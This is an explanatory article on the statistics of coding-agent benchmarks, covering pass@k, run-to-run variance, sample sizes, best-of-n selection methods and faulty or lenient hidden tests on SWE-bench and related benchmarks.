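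Attempts cost money, so researchers also try to predict pass@k for a *k* larger than the number of attempts they made. The standard formula is undefined for such a *k*, so *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a modelling problem. Any such prediction depends on an assumption about the hardest tasks. With one attempt per task, agents A and B both pass about half the time, and adding more tasks would not distinguish them. A pass@1 of 50% implies only that pass@10 is between 50% and 99.9%, and those limits are the actual pass@10 scores of A and B.

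Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a general version of this. With *n* attempts per task, the results cannot in general determine pass@k for any *k* larger than *n*, however many tasks there are. Using data that Brown and colleagues had published, with 10,000 attempts per problem, they examined what an evaluator who saw only 16 attempts per problem could infer about the failure rate after 1,000 attempts. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest failure rate consistent with the data ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest.

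With 64 attempts, the forecast range narrowed to about 3% for two models on one set of mathematics problems, and to almost nothing for one of those models on another set, so a forecast can sometimes be good. On the contest programming problems, a gap remained even with 10,000 attempts. The model never solved 87 of the 140 problems, and its estimated failure rate after 1,000 attempts was 71.3% if those problems were impossible for it, or 67.8% if they were only very hard. Singh and Singh recommend publishing forecasts separately from measured scores.

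### How much scores vary from run to run

Bjarnason and colleagues collected ten runs on SWE-bench Verified for each of the 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. The table gives each combination's average score and the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a single run's score from that average.

| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
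|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The median standard deviation is 1.5 points. With that much variation, two sets of runs by the same agent would differ by two points or more about a third of the time. A developer who ran the benchmark ten times and published only the best result could gain a few points without changing the agent.

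Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation, which stayed the same or grew in all six pairs. DeepSWE-preview also lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. The lower temperature only delayed the point where two runs diverged. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median moved from the 5th token to the 56th, which is still very early in the run.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce randomness in scores, even where this makes answers repeatable. A model that would have passed one task 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may then always pass the first and never pass the second. Chance still affects the score through which tasks the benchmark happens to include.

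The scaffold affected Devstral-2's score more than temperature or chance did. In R2E-Gym at temperature 0, the model scored 35.4% with one attempt and 60.3% with five, and this 24.9-point gain was the largest in the study. In nano-agent, it scored 63.8% with one attempt.

### Uncertainty from few runs and from few tasks

A benchmark score can be off for two reasons. The agent may have been lucky in its runs, or the benchmark may contain tasks that happen to suit it. Each has its own standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. For *M* tasks with *n* runs each, where *p* is the per-task success rate:

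run error = √( average of *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n* × *M*) )

task error = √( variance of *p* across tasks / *M* )

total error = √( run error² + task error² )

About 95% of the time, the true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate. Adding tasks reduces both the error from the choice of tasks and the error from variation between runs, while adding runs reduces only the second.

With one run per task on 500 tasks, agents A and B both have a total error of 2.2 points. Agent A's results never change between runs, so all of its error is task error, and ten runs per task leave it at 2.2. All of agent B's error is run error, and ten runs per task cut it to 0.7. Miller works out a case in between, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Going from one run per task to four halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but an unlimited number of runs would remove only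 two thirds of the one-run variance.

The true values of *p* are unknown in practice, so an evaluator has to estimate the error from the results. To estimate the total error, the evaluator can take the average result on each task, calculate the standard deviation of those *M* averages, and divide by √*M*. The same method works for pass@k and pass^k, with the per-task estimates in place of the averages. Estimating the run error alone requires at least two runs per task. The evaluator calculates (*c*/*n*) × (1 − *c*/*n*) / (*n* − 1) for each task, averages these values over the tasks, divides by *M*, and takes the square root.

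A common mistake in calculating the standard error is to treat each run as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average of 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 results as independent gave 2.5. More runs per task would shrink the incorrect figure towards zero, even though the test would still cover only 20 tasks.

This affects published scores. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, tested coding agents three times on each of 284 tasks, which involve answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and restructuring code. Unusually, they report pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 together, though they give pass@3 only in a chart. These are four of the agents:

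| Agent | pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% |
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% |

The extra column is useful for comparing Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6. Sonnet is only 3.3 points behind on pass@1 but 8.5 points behind on pass^3, so it repeats its successes much less often. The scores at the top are less informative, since the first two agents differ by 1.6 points on pass@1 and tie on pass^3.

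Raghavendra and colleagues give a 95% interval of ±3.3 points for GPT 5.4, which is what one gets by treating its 852 runs as 852 separate tasks. The published pass@1 and pass^3 are enough to estimate the correct interval, which depends on the score being estimated. For the agent's true score on these 284 tasks, it is between ±1.8 and ±2.5 points, so the published interval is too wide. For its score on similar tasks in general, it is between ±4.5 and ±5.2 points, so the published interval is too narrow.

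When someone compares two agents on a fixed list of tasks, only the run error matters. But most people read a coding score as a sign of how an agent will do on other work, so the task error matters too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model gave the same answer every time it was asked a given question, another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

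The formula for task error assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool, and benchmark tasks rarely are. SWE-bench takes all its tasks from 12 repositories, and an agent that understands one Django issue probably has an advantage on others. Miller calculated standard errors that allow for related questions and found them up to three times as large as those that assume independence on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. No formula can correct for differences between a benchmark's tasks and the work someone wants done.

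If an agent passes a task in all ten runs, the estimated run error for that task is zero. This can understate the true error, because an agent with a true success rate of 74% would pass all ten runs about one time in twenty.

### How many runs a two-point difference needs

For a fixed set of tasks, the number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference, *d*, and on σ, the standard deviation of the score when each task gets one run:

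runs per task for each agent = 2 × (2.8 × σ / *d*)²

The factor 2.8 combines two conventional requirements, a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With σ at 1.5 points and a true difference of 2 points, the result is 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs per task. On 500 tasks that makes 9,000 runs for the two agents together. Bjarnason and colleagues did the calculation for the lowest, median and highest variation in their data:

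| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. A single run per task is enough to detect a 10-point improvement in nearly all cases, but it provides little evidence about the two- and three-point gains that developers often announce.

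These numbers apply only to comparing agents on the same 500 tasks. To show that one agent is better on similar tasks in general, the evaluator also has to overcome the task error, and should start by comparing the agents task by task. If the same tasks are hard for both agents, subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task removes much of the noise. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, with one attempt per problem and no pairing, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results lowers this to 8 points, and pairing them after averaging many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

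Even a paired comparison may require more tasks than a benchmark has. Suppose agent X is 2 points better than agent Y on average, but the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the run-to-run variation equals the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found. The evaluator would need about 5,200 tasks to meet the same two requirements with one run per task, and about 1,300 with nine runs per task. Even unlimited runs would require about 800 tasks, so a 500-task benchmark would be too small regardless of the number of runs.

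Adding new tasks is a more efficient use of runs here than repeating old ones, since 5,200 tasks with one run each take less than half as much computing as 1,300 tasks with nine runs each. But writing good tasks is slow and expensive, so most evaluators can only add runs. Adding runs helps more when the models being compared are closely related. When Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, the task error was only about a sixth of the run error, so averaging over runs removed most of the noise.

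A company choosing an agent for one particular job has no other tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied this situation using one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each result on a continuous scale by how well the improved program ranked late flights above punctual ones. They ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each. Scores varied more between identical runs of a typical combination than between the averages of the six combinations.

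If the company had run each of two combinations three times and kept the one with the better average, it would have chosen the weaker one 28% to 44% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A larger model was very clearly better over 156 runs, but the smaller model still did better in 28% of comparisons of one run each.

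## Choosing one answer from many attempts

Pass@k measures what a user would get if something always picked out a working answer from the *k* attempts whenever there was one. Chen and colleagues compared it to having the best program chosen by an oracle that already knows the hidden tests. A company that uses an agent to repair its software has no oracle, but it can run the agent several times and use another method to choose which result to submit. This is called best-of-*n*, and how close its success rate comes to the pass@k score depends on the method.

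A system can choose an answer without the hidden tests by taking a majority vote, comparing the probabilities that the model gave its own answers, running tests that it can see or write itself, or rating the answers with a scoring model.

### Majority vote

On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator only has to count letters. If seven attempts give B, D, B, A, B, D and C, the evaluator chooses B, which has three votes. OpenAI has scored job-interview questions this way, with 32 answers per question.

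The answer with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Voting can therefore help a model that is usually wrong, as long as its mistakes are spread across different answers. The table shows the chance that the vote picks the right answer on two invented tasks, with ties broken at random.

| Attempts | Right answer 40%, wrong answers 35% and 25% | Right answer 30%, wrong answers 45% and 25% |
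|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 5 | 44% | 27% |
| 100 | 71% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 97% | under 0.1% |

As attempts accumulate, each answer's share of the votes settles near the probability that the model gives it. The vote's chance of being correct therefore approaches 100% if the right answer is the most likely one and 0% if it isn't, though this can take many attempts when two answers are close. If a wrong answer has a probability of 45% and the right one 30%, 100 attempts will almost certainly include the right answer, so pass@100 is close to 100%, but the vote picks the right answer only 4% of the time.

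More votes can therefore lower a benchmark score. Suppose half the tasks have that popular wrong answer, and the model gets the other half right 90% of the time. The score would be 60% with one attempt, 63% with five and 52% with 100. The first few votes correct occasional errors on the easy tasks, but many more votes make the popular wrong answer almost certain to win on the hard ones.

Voting on programs means grouping those whose outputs agree and picking one from the largest group. This works when correct programs behave alike and wrong ones fail in different ways, but not when many attempts misread the task in the same way. Voting is harder to apply to repairs in a large codebase, because two correct repairs may behave differently in ways the issue doesn't specify, such as the wording of an error message.

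### The model's own probabilities

A model computes the probability of each token as it writes, so collecting these probabilities takes no extra computation. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole program, but this favours short programs because every extra token lowers the product. A 50-token program with a probability of 90% per token has a total probability of about 0.5%, while a 100-token program with 94% per token has only 0.2%. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes the penalty for length and ranks the longer program first. Chen and colleagues found that choosing programs by this average worked better than choosing at random, while choosing by the product could do slightly worse than random.

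The main result was for Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt. It solved 44.5% when the researchers generated 100 programs per problem and submitted the one with the highest average log-probability. At least one of the 100 programs was correct on 77.5% of the problems, so choosing by log-probability gained 6.8 of the 39.8 percentage points available, or 17%.

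That is a weak result, but choosing by probability gained about 12 points, rather than 6.8, over a random pick from the same 100 programs. Those programs were sampled at a high temperature, at which a single attempt passed only 32.2% of the time.

The researchers also tried a second model, trained to describe code in words. They ranked each program by how likely this model was to produce the original task description from it. Choosing the top-ranked program worked better than choosing at random, but not better than choosing by average log-probability. Both methods rely on a model's probability estimates, which can be high even for a program that contains a common mistake.

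### Visible and self-written tests

Running a program gives information that the model's probabilities lack. Chen and colleagues showed this on APPS, a benchmark of contest-style problems whose descriptions include three worked examples. They generated 1,000 programs per problem with the base Codex model and kept only those that passed the three examples. On introductory problems, a program picked from this filtered set passed the hidden tests 22.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% without filtering. An oracle choosing from all 1,000 would have scored 25.0%, so filtering on the three examples achieved 89% of the possible gain. The hidden tests in APPS are weak, so some programs that passed them were probably wrong, but this affects all three scores.

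*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system that combined this kind of filtering with a vote. AlphaCode generated up to millions of programs per contest problem, half in Python and half in C++. Its prompts included random topic labels and difficulty ratings to make the programs more varied. About 99% of the programs failed the example tests in the problem statement and were removed, and on roughly one problem in ten, none passed.

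Thousands of programs could remain, many of them the same solution in different code. A second model therefore wrote new test inputs, and the system grouped programs that produced the same outputs on them. AlphaCode then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. In simulated entries to ten Codeforces contests, it placed on average 54.3% of the way down the rankings.

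The researchers scored such systems with *n*@*k*, the percentage of problems solved when a system generates *k* programs and may submit *n* of them. So 1@1 is the same as pass@1, and *k*@*k* is the same as pass@k. Best-of-*n* corresponds to 1@*k*, where the system must choose a single program to submit. A 10@*k* score is more lenient because it counts a problem as solved if any of the ten submissions passes, which leaves the final choice among them to the official grader.

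A software repository's existing tests only show whether a repair has broken something else. CodeMonkeys, a 2025 system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, addresses this by having the model write a test script along with each repair and revise both after seeing the results. The system produces ten pairs per issue, runs the tests on the candidate repairs, and keeps the three repairs that pass the most tests. A model then chooses one of the three in a separate selection step.

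When a model writes tests for its own code, the tests can repeat the code's mistakes. A model that wrongly counts list positions from one will probably write a test that expects the wrong output. Pooling tests from ten attempts helps if only one or two make this mistake, but if most do, a correct solution will fail most of the tests.

### Scoring models and the two scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

A scoring model reads a task and a proposed answer and returns a number that estimates how good the answer is. Unlike a vote, it can give the top score to an answer that only a few attempts produced. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using a scoring model and the computing equivalent of 256 attempts. The scoring model kept improving the result beyond the point where majority voting stopped helping.

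Anthropic used a similar method on SWE-bench Verified, described in the appendix to *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025). The system made several attempts in parallel and discarded patches that broke the repository's visible regression tests, which check that existing features still work. A scoring model ranked the rest, and the system submitted the top one. It used no information from the hidden tests. This procedure scored 70.3%, while a single attempt scored 63.7% on the same 489 tasks.

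The other 11 tasks did not run properly on the company's servers. Anthropic counted them as failures in its ordinary pass@1 score but left them out of the 70.3% score. Counting them lowers the pass@1 score from 63.7% to about 62.3%, so the two headline scores differ by 8 points, although the gain on the same tasks was 6.6.

The 70.3% is a legitimate score, but it measures a larger system that includes the extra attempts, the test filter and the scoring model. Anthropic wrote at the top of its product page, *The best AI for developers*, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "leads on SWE-bench Verified" with this score. Customers could not buy the full system, since Anthropic said parallel sampling was not available in the deployed model. The appendix did not give the number of attempts, so readers could not work out how much computing the extra points took.

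Three months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reported results for the company's next models, this time on all 500 tasks. Parallel attempts raised Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called the presentation arguably misleading because the higher scores came from a version that users could not access.

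I think that criticism is fair for someone choosing which model to buy, but less so for someone asking what skilled users could do with the model, because outsiders can build a selection system too. The developers of Trae, a coding tool, scored between 60.6% and 62.6% with single attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They scored 70.6% with a system that filtered candidate patches using regression tests and had an agent choose the final one. The candidates came from several models, so some of the gain may be due to the other models.

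All these scores are now out of date. In Vals AI's September ranking, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so a perfect selector could add at most three points.

### Why an imperfect checker limits the gains

A system with an automatic checker can also keep making attempts until one passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that repeated attempts can't make up for a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers, however much computing the system uses.

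Suppose that on one task, 10% of attempts are right and pass the check, 5% are wrong but pass anyway, and the check rejects the other 85%. After ten attempts, there is a 54% chance that the system has submitted a right answer and a 27% chance that it has submitted a wrong one. Otherwise, it hasn't submitted anything yet. After 100 attempts, it has almost certainly submitted an answer, and the chance that this answer is right is 10/15, or 67%. More attempts can't raise that chance, because they don't change the share of passing answers that are right. A stronger model that solves the task 70% of the time on its first attempt will therefore do better, however many attempts the weaker one gets.

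Stroebl and colleagues generated at least 200 programs per task with each model, used HumanEval's original tests as the checker, and then graded the accepted programs with HumanEval+, which has many more tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and for some models the limit on accuracy from repeated attempts was below what GPT-4o achieved with one attempt. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

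Resampling is harder to justify when wrong answers do damage. If a correct program earns one point and an accepted wrong one loses four, the system in the example above would lose an average of two thirds of a point per program submitted, so it would do better to submit nothing. With this scoring, the researchers found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computing was free. Easy tasks yield a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to harder tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

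These numbers come from 2024 models writing short functions, and I wouldn't apply the limit of five attempts to current agents. For some models, the rate of wrong answers grew slowly and the best limit was much higher. Human programmers wrote the tests, and the researchers expect that model-written tests could make the problem worse, partly by rejecting correct programs.

The argument applies to models of any age, as long as the system submits the first answer that passes a fixed check and some wrong answers also pass. But a better checker raises the limit, and a system that compares several accepted answers can do better than one that takes the first. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on better checkers and treat checking as a subfield with its own benchmarks.

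### Better checkers for coding agents

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) distinguish the chance that a set of attempts contains a right answer from the chance that a system can recognise it. They ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, eight times on each SWE-bench Verified task. Model-based critics first reject weak candidates, then a model compares the remaining ones in pairs, with repeated votes. The candidate that wins the most comparisons becomes the answer.

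*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to score whole agent runs instead of only the final code. The table compares both results with the older Codex results. The last column is the gain from choosing divided by the gain a perfect choice would have given.

| Candidates | Attempts | One attempt | Chosen answer | At least one right | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
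| Codex-S on HumanEval, chosen by probability | 100 | 37.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 17% |
| Codex on introductory APPS problems, chosen by visible tests | 1,000 | 4.1% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, chosen by critics and comparisons | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, chosen by model scores | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The last column doesn't rank the methods reliably, because the models, tasks and numbers of attempts all differ. It does show that pass@k is a poor guide to what a system can deliver. Codex-S produced at least one right answer on more than three quarters of the problems, but choosing by probability recovered only 17% of the possible gain.

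Sunkaraneni and colleagues show mathematically that a comparison method needs to be only slightly better than chance, as long as its errors are independent. If each comparison picks the right patch 55% of the time, a majority of 101 comparisons picks it about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, which is the same problem that arises when the most popular answer is wrong. They also found that a misaligned comparison method can lower the score.

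The information given to the checker also matters. With more information about the repository, a checker picked the right patch in 59% of comparisons, up from 54% on the same candidate patches from the model Qwen3.6-27B. It recovered 40% of the possible gain, up from 24%.

A model that rates agent runs on a scale often gives two of them the same score. This happened in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. To separate such runs, Kwok and colleagues average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. For example, a run with a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40% chance of a 16 averages 15.4, while a run with a 90% chance of a 15 and a 10% chance of a 14 averages 14.9. An ordinary rating would be 15 for both.

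With scores averaged over a 20-level scale in this way, the correct run scored higher in 77.5% of pairs, up from 73.1%. In one pair, both runs produced a faster version of a slow database query. The successful agent had waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs, while the other had tested its version only on a new database it had made. A checker that reads the whole run can use that difference even if the two queries look equally good.

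Comparing every pair of 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons. To reduce this number, Kwok and colleagues first arrange the candidates in a ring and compare each with its neighbours, then compare all of them with a few early leaders. With three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons.

Smaller models could still gain a good deal from better selection. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) ran two open models 16 times each on every SWE-bench Verified task. Choosing an attempt at random would have solved 22.6% of the tasks with Qwen3-32B and 39.6% with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, while choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have solved 51.4% and 65.6%.

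Extra attempts and checking both use tokens that could have gone to a single longer attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the value of parallel attempts depends strongly on the type of task and the budget. Larger budgets in general helped much less on its two software engineering benchmarks than on its mathematics and cybersecurity tests. *LatentSift* (2026) reports the tokens spent on checking, including on writing tests, alongside the share of tasks solved. An evaluator who publishes a best-of-*n* score should do the same and give pass@1 and pass@k for the same set of attempts. The evaluator should also fix the selection method before seeing any hidden-test results, because tuning it on those results would leak information about the answers into the choice.

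Stroebl and colleagues also called for separate benchmarks for checkers, and researchers have begun to build them. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures whether a set of tests accepts correct patches and rejects incorrect ones. It uses 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 repository tasks from three existing benchmarks. The researchers labelled a patch correct if it passed the official tests, so a checker loses points for rejecting a faulty patch that those tests accepted.

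## Grading with hidden tests

Every score so far, from pass@1 to best-of-*n*, counts an attempt as a success if it passes the hidden tests. However, the tests can accept a wrong or incomplete solution (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false fail).

### One failed test out of ten

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks use two groups of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests check the new behaviour, and pass-to-pass tests check that existing features still work. A submission must pass every test in both groups.

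The second check is limited because the grader runs only the test files that the human programmer changed, as Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* for the research organisation Epoch AI. An agent can therefore break a feature elsewhere in the project and still pass.

Suppose a task has two fail-to-pass tests and eight pass-to-pass tests.

| Submission | New behaviour | Existing features | Share of tests passed | All-or-nothing score |
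|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change at all | 0 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 80% | 0% |
| Half the repair | 1 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 90% | 0% |
| Whole repair, but one old feature broken | 2 of 2 | 7 of 8 | 90% | 0% |
| Whole repair | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 100% |

If eight of ten hidden tests pass before an agent changes any code, an agent that does nothing scores 80%. A score of 90% therefore doesn't show that the job is nearly finished. The agent may have done half the work, or done all of it but broken something else. It may also have done everything correctly and failed one test because the test was faulty.

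All-or-nothing grading is the better default for an unsupervised agent, because nobody will finish an incomplete repair or notice a broken feature. However, it hides how close failed solutions came to passing, and a single faulty test can fail a correct solution.

Requiring a program to pass every hidden test becomes very strict when a task has many tests. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a working program and its documentation and asked them to rebuild the program from scratch. The median task had 770 hidden tests. If a rebuilt program had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would have a 46% chance of passing all 770.

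In a study published in May 2026, Yang and colleagues tested nine models on 200 tasks, and no model passed every test on any task. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Yang and colleagues also report the share of tests passed, but consider it meaningful only for comparing models, since one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

### Partial credit with conditions

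An evaluator can give partial credit without rewarding an agent for doing nothing. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), engineers wrote 100 tasks for the talent company Toptal, each with its own weighted list of criteria. The weights for each task add up to 1, and the unchanged code must score 0.

Some criteria are "blockers", which cap the score if the submission fails them. With ten equally weighted criteria, a submission that meets nine would normally score 0.9, but if the missed criterion were a blocker with a cap of 0.6, the score would be 0.6. Fourteen tasks also have "gates", such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, and failing a gate reduces the score to 0.

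Each of seven models attempted every task five times. The table gives results for four of them. There are 100 tasks, so the last two columns correspond to pass@5 and pass^5 when a pass requires full credit.

| Model | Average with partial credit | Runs with full credit | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
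| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The two leading models earn about two thirds of the available credit but fully solve a task only about a quarter of the time. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who plans to use their work unchecked. Partial credit is more useful near the bottom of the table, where it distinguishes between models that almost never finish a task. Scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately selected tasks that current models found difficult.

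Which model ranks first depends on the scoring rule. Claude Opus 5.5 has more tasks that it solves at least once, while GPT-6 Astra has more that it solves on every attempt. The 3.6-point gap between their partial-credit averages is not statistically significant.

That gap also depends on which runs were counted. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran any run that hit the limit on steps or output tokens, which happened 27 times with Claude Opus 5.5 and apparently never with GPT-6 Astra. Counting those 27 runs as zeros would lower Claude Opus 5.5's average to about 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra's.

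### Correct solutions that fail

Partial credit doesn't protect an agent from faulty tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found material faults in the tests or the task description of 59.4% of the tasks:

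- On 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required implementation details the description didn't mention.
- On 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked features the description didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pyreverse, a part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program, to read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds). The human programmer's repair added a function named `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import this function by name, but the name never appears in the issue.

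An agent could solve the problem with a function called `read_type_hint`, or without adding a function at all. The test file would then fail to load, with an import error, because it imports `get_annotation`. None of the tests in that file would run, even those unrelated to type hints, so giving partial credit for the share of tests passed would not help either.

A task from the mathematics library SymPy shows the opposite fault. The human repair fixed three separate issues with one function, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed the problem they were given and then failed the tests for the other two.

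OpenAI audited tasks that o3 had trouble with, and impossible tests are one reason a model has trouble, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum, but there may not be many more tasks of this kind, since o3 consistently passed the rest. The audit is much less informative about false passes, because o3 would have consistently solved any task with very lenient tests, and OpenAI would have left that task out.

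In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated a lower error rate for SWE-bench Verified, between 5% and 10%. The top five submissions on the leaderboard had all failed to solve the same 85 tasks. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid because of unclear descriptions or overly restrictive tests. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised it to 10%.

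The disagreement is real, because the two estimates cover similar faults and Brand and Denain said they had judged tasks very strictly to get an upper bound. OpenAI's count probably deserves more weight because it rests on more tasks and more reviewers. But outsiders can't compare the two task by task because OpenAI didn't publish its labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

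OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its original codebase, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, which identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

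This audit started from the full public set, so its percentages apply to the whole benchmark. They may still be too low, because the deeper reviews left out the 445 tasks that the filter didn't select.

Recent scores seem too high for benchmarks with so many faulty tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the lower of OpenAI's two counts, only 531 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests can explain about 30 of these passes, since the agent review found that 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks had such tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI reported a score of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, which means the model failed only 15 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty.

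Some of those faults may have been less serious than the reviewers thought, or the models may have guessed the missing details. Models can also reproduce such details from training. For example, the tests for one Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on that task mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

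All-or-nothing grading makes false fails more damaging when a problem has several parts. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark of research-level scientific programming in which a model solves a problem only if it passes every subproblem. They found 192 faults that could cause the grader to reject correct solutions, affecting 58 of 64 problems. In one problem, the model had to split a matrix into two factors. Two sign conventions were equally valid and the prompt didn't specify which to use, but the grader accepted only one.

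After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 98.3% of subproblems, up from 58.2%, and 92.2% of whole problems, up from 23.4%. Each of the 12 models gained 29 to 40 points on subproblems and 53 to 70 on whole problems. The researchers repaired the task descriptions as well as the tests, so some of the gain may come from clearer instructions. Still, the best models could solve most of these problems, though they had passed only about a quarter before the corrections.

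### Wrong solutions that pass

Liu, Xia and colleagues had noticed false passes by 2023, when their paper *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced EvalPlus, a system that gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. ChatGPT wrote some difficult inputs for each problem, a program produced many variations of them, and the grader compared each submission's outputs with those of a reference solution.

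One problem asked for a function that returns the elements two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a collection that doesn't preserve order. The original tests didn't catch this. The new tests lowered pass@k across 26 models, with the largest drop ranging from 19.3% to 28.9% depending on *k*. They also moved two open models ahead of ChatGPT in the ranking.

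These models are long out of date, but weak tests are still common. In the July 2026 audit, the agent review found that the main fault in 4.1% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks was low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature. The engineers put the figure at 9.4%, the largest difference between the two reviews. Low-coverage tests may be easier to miss because they don't produce suspicious failures.

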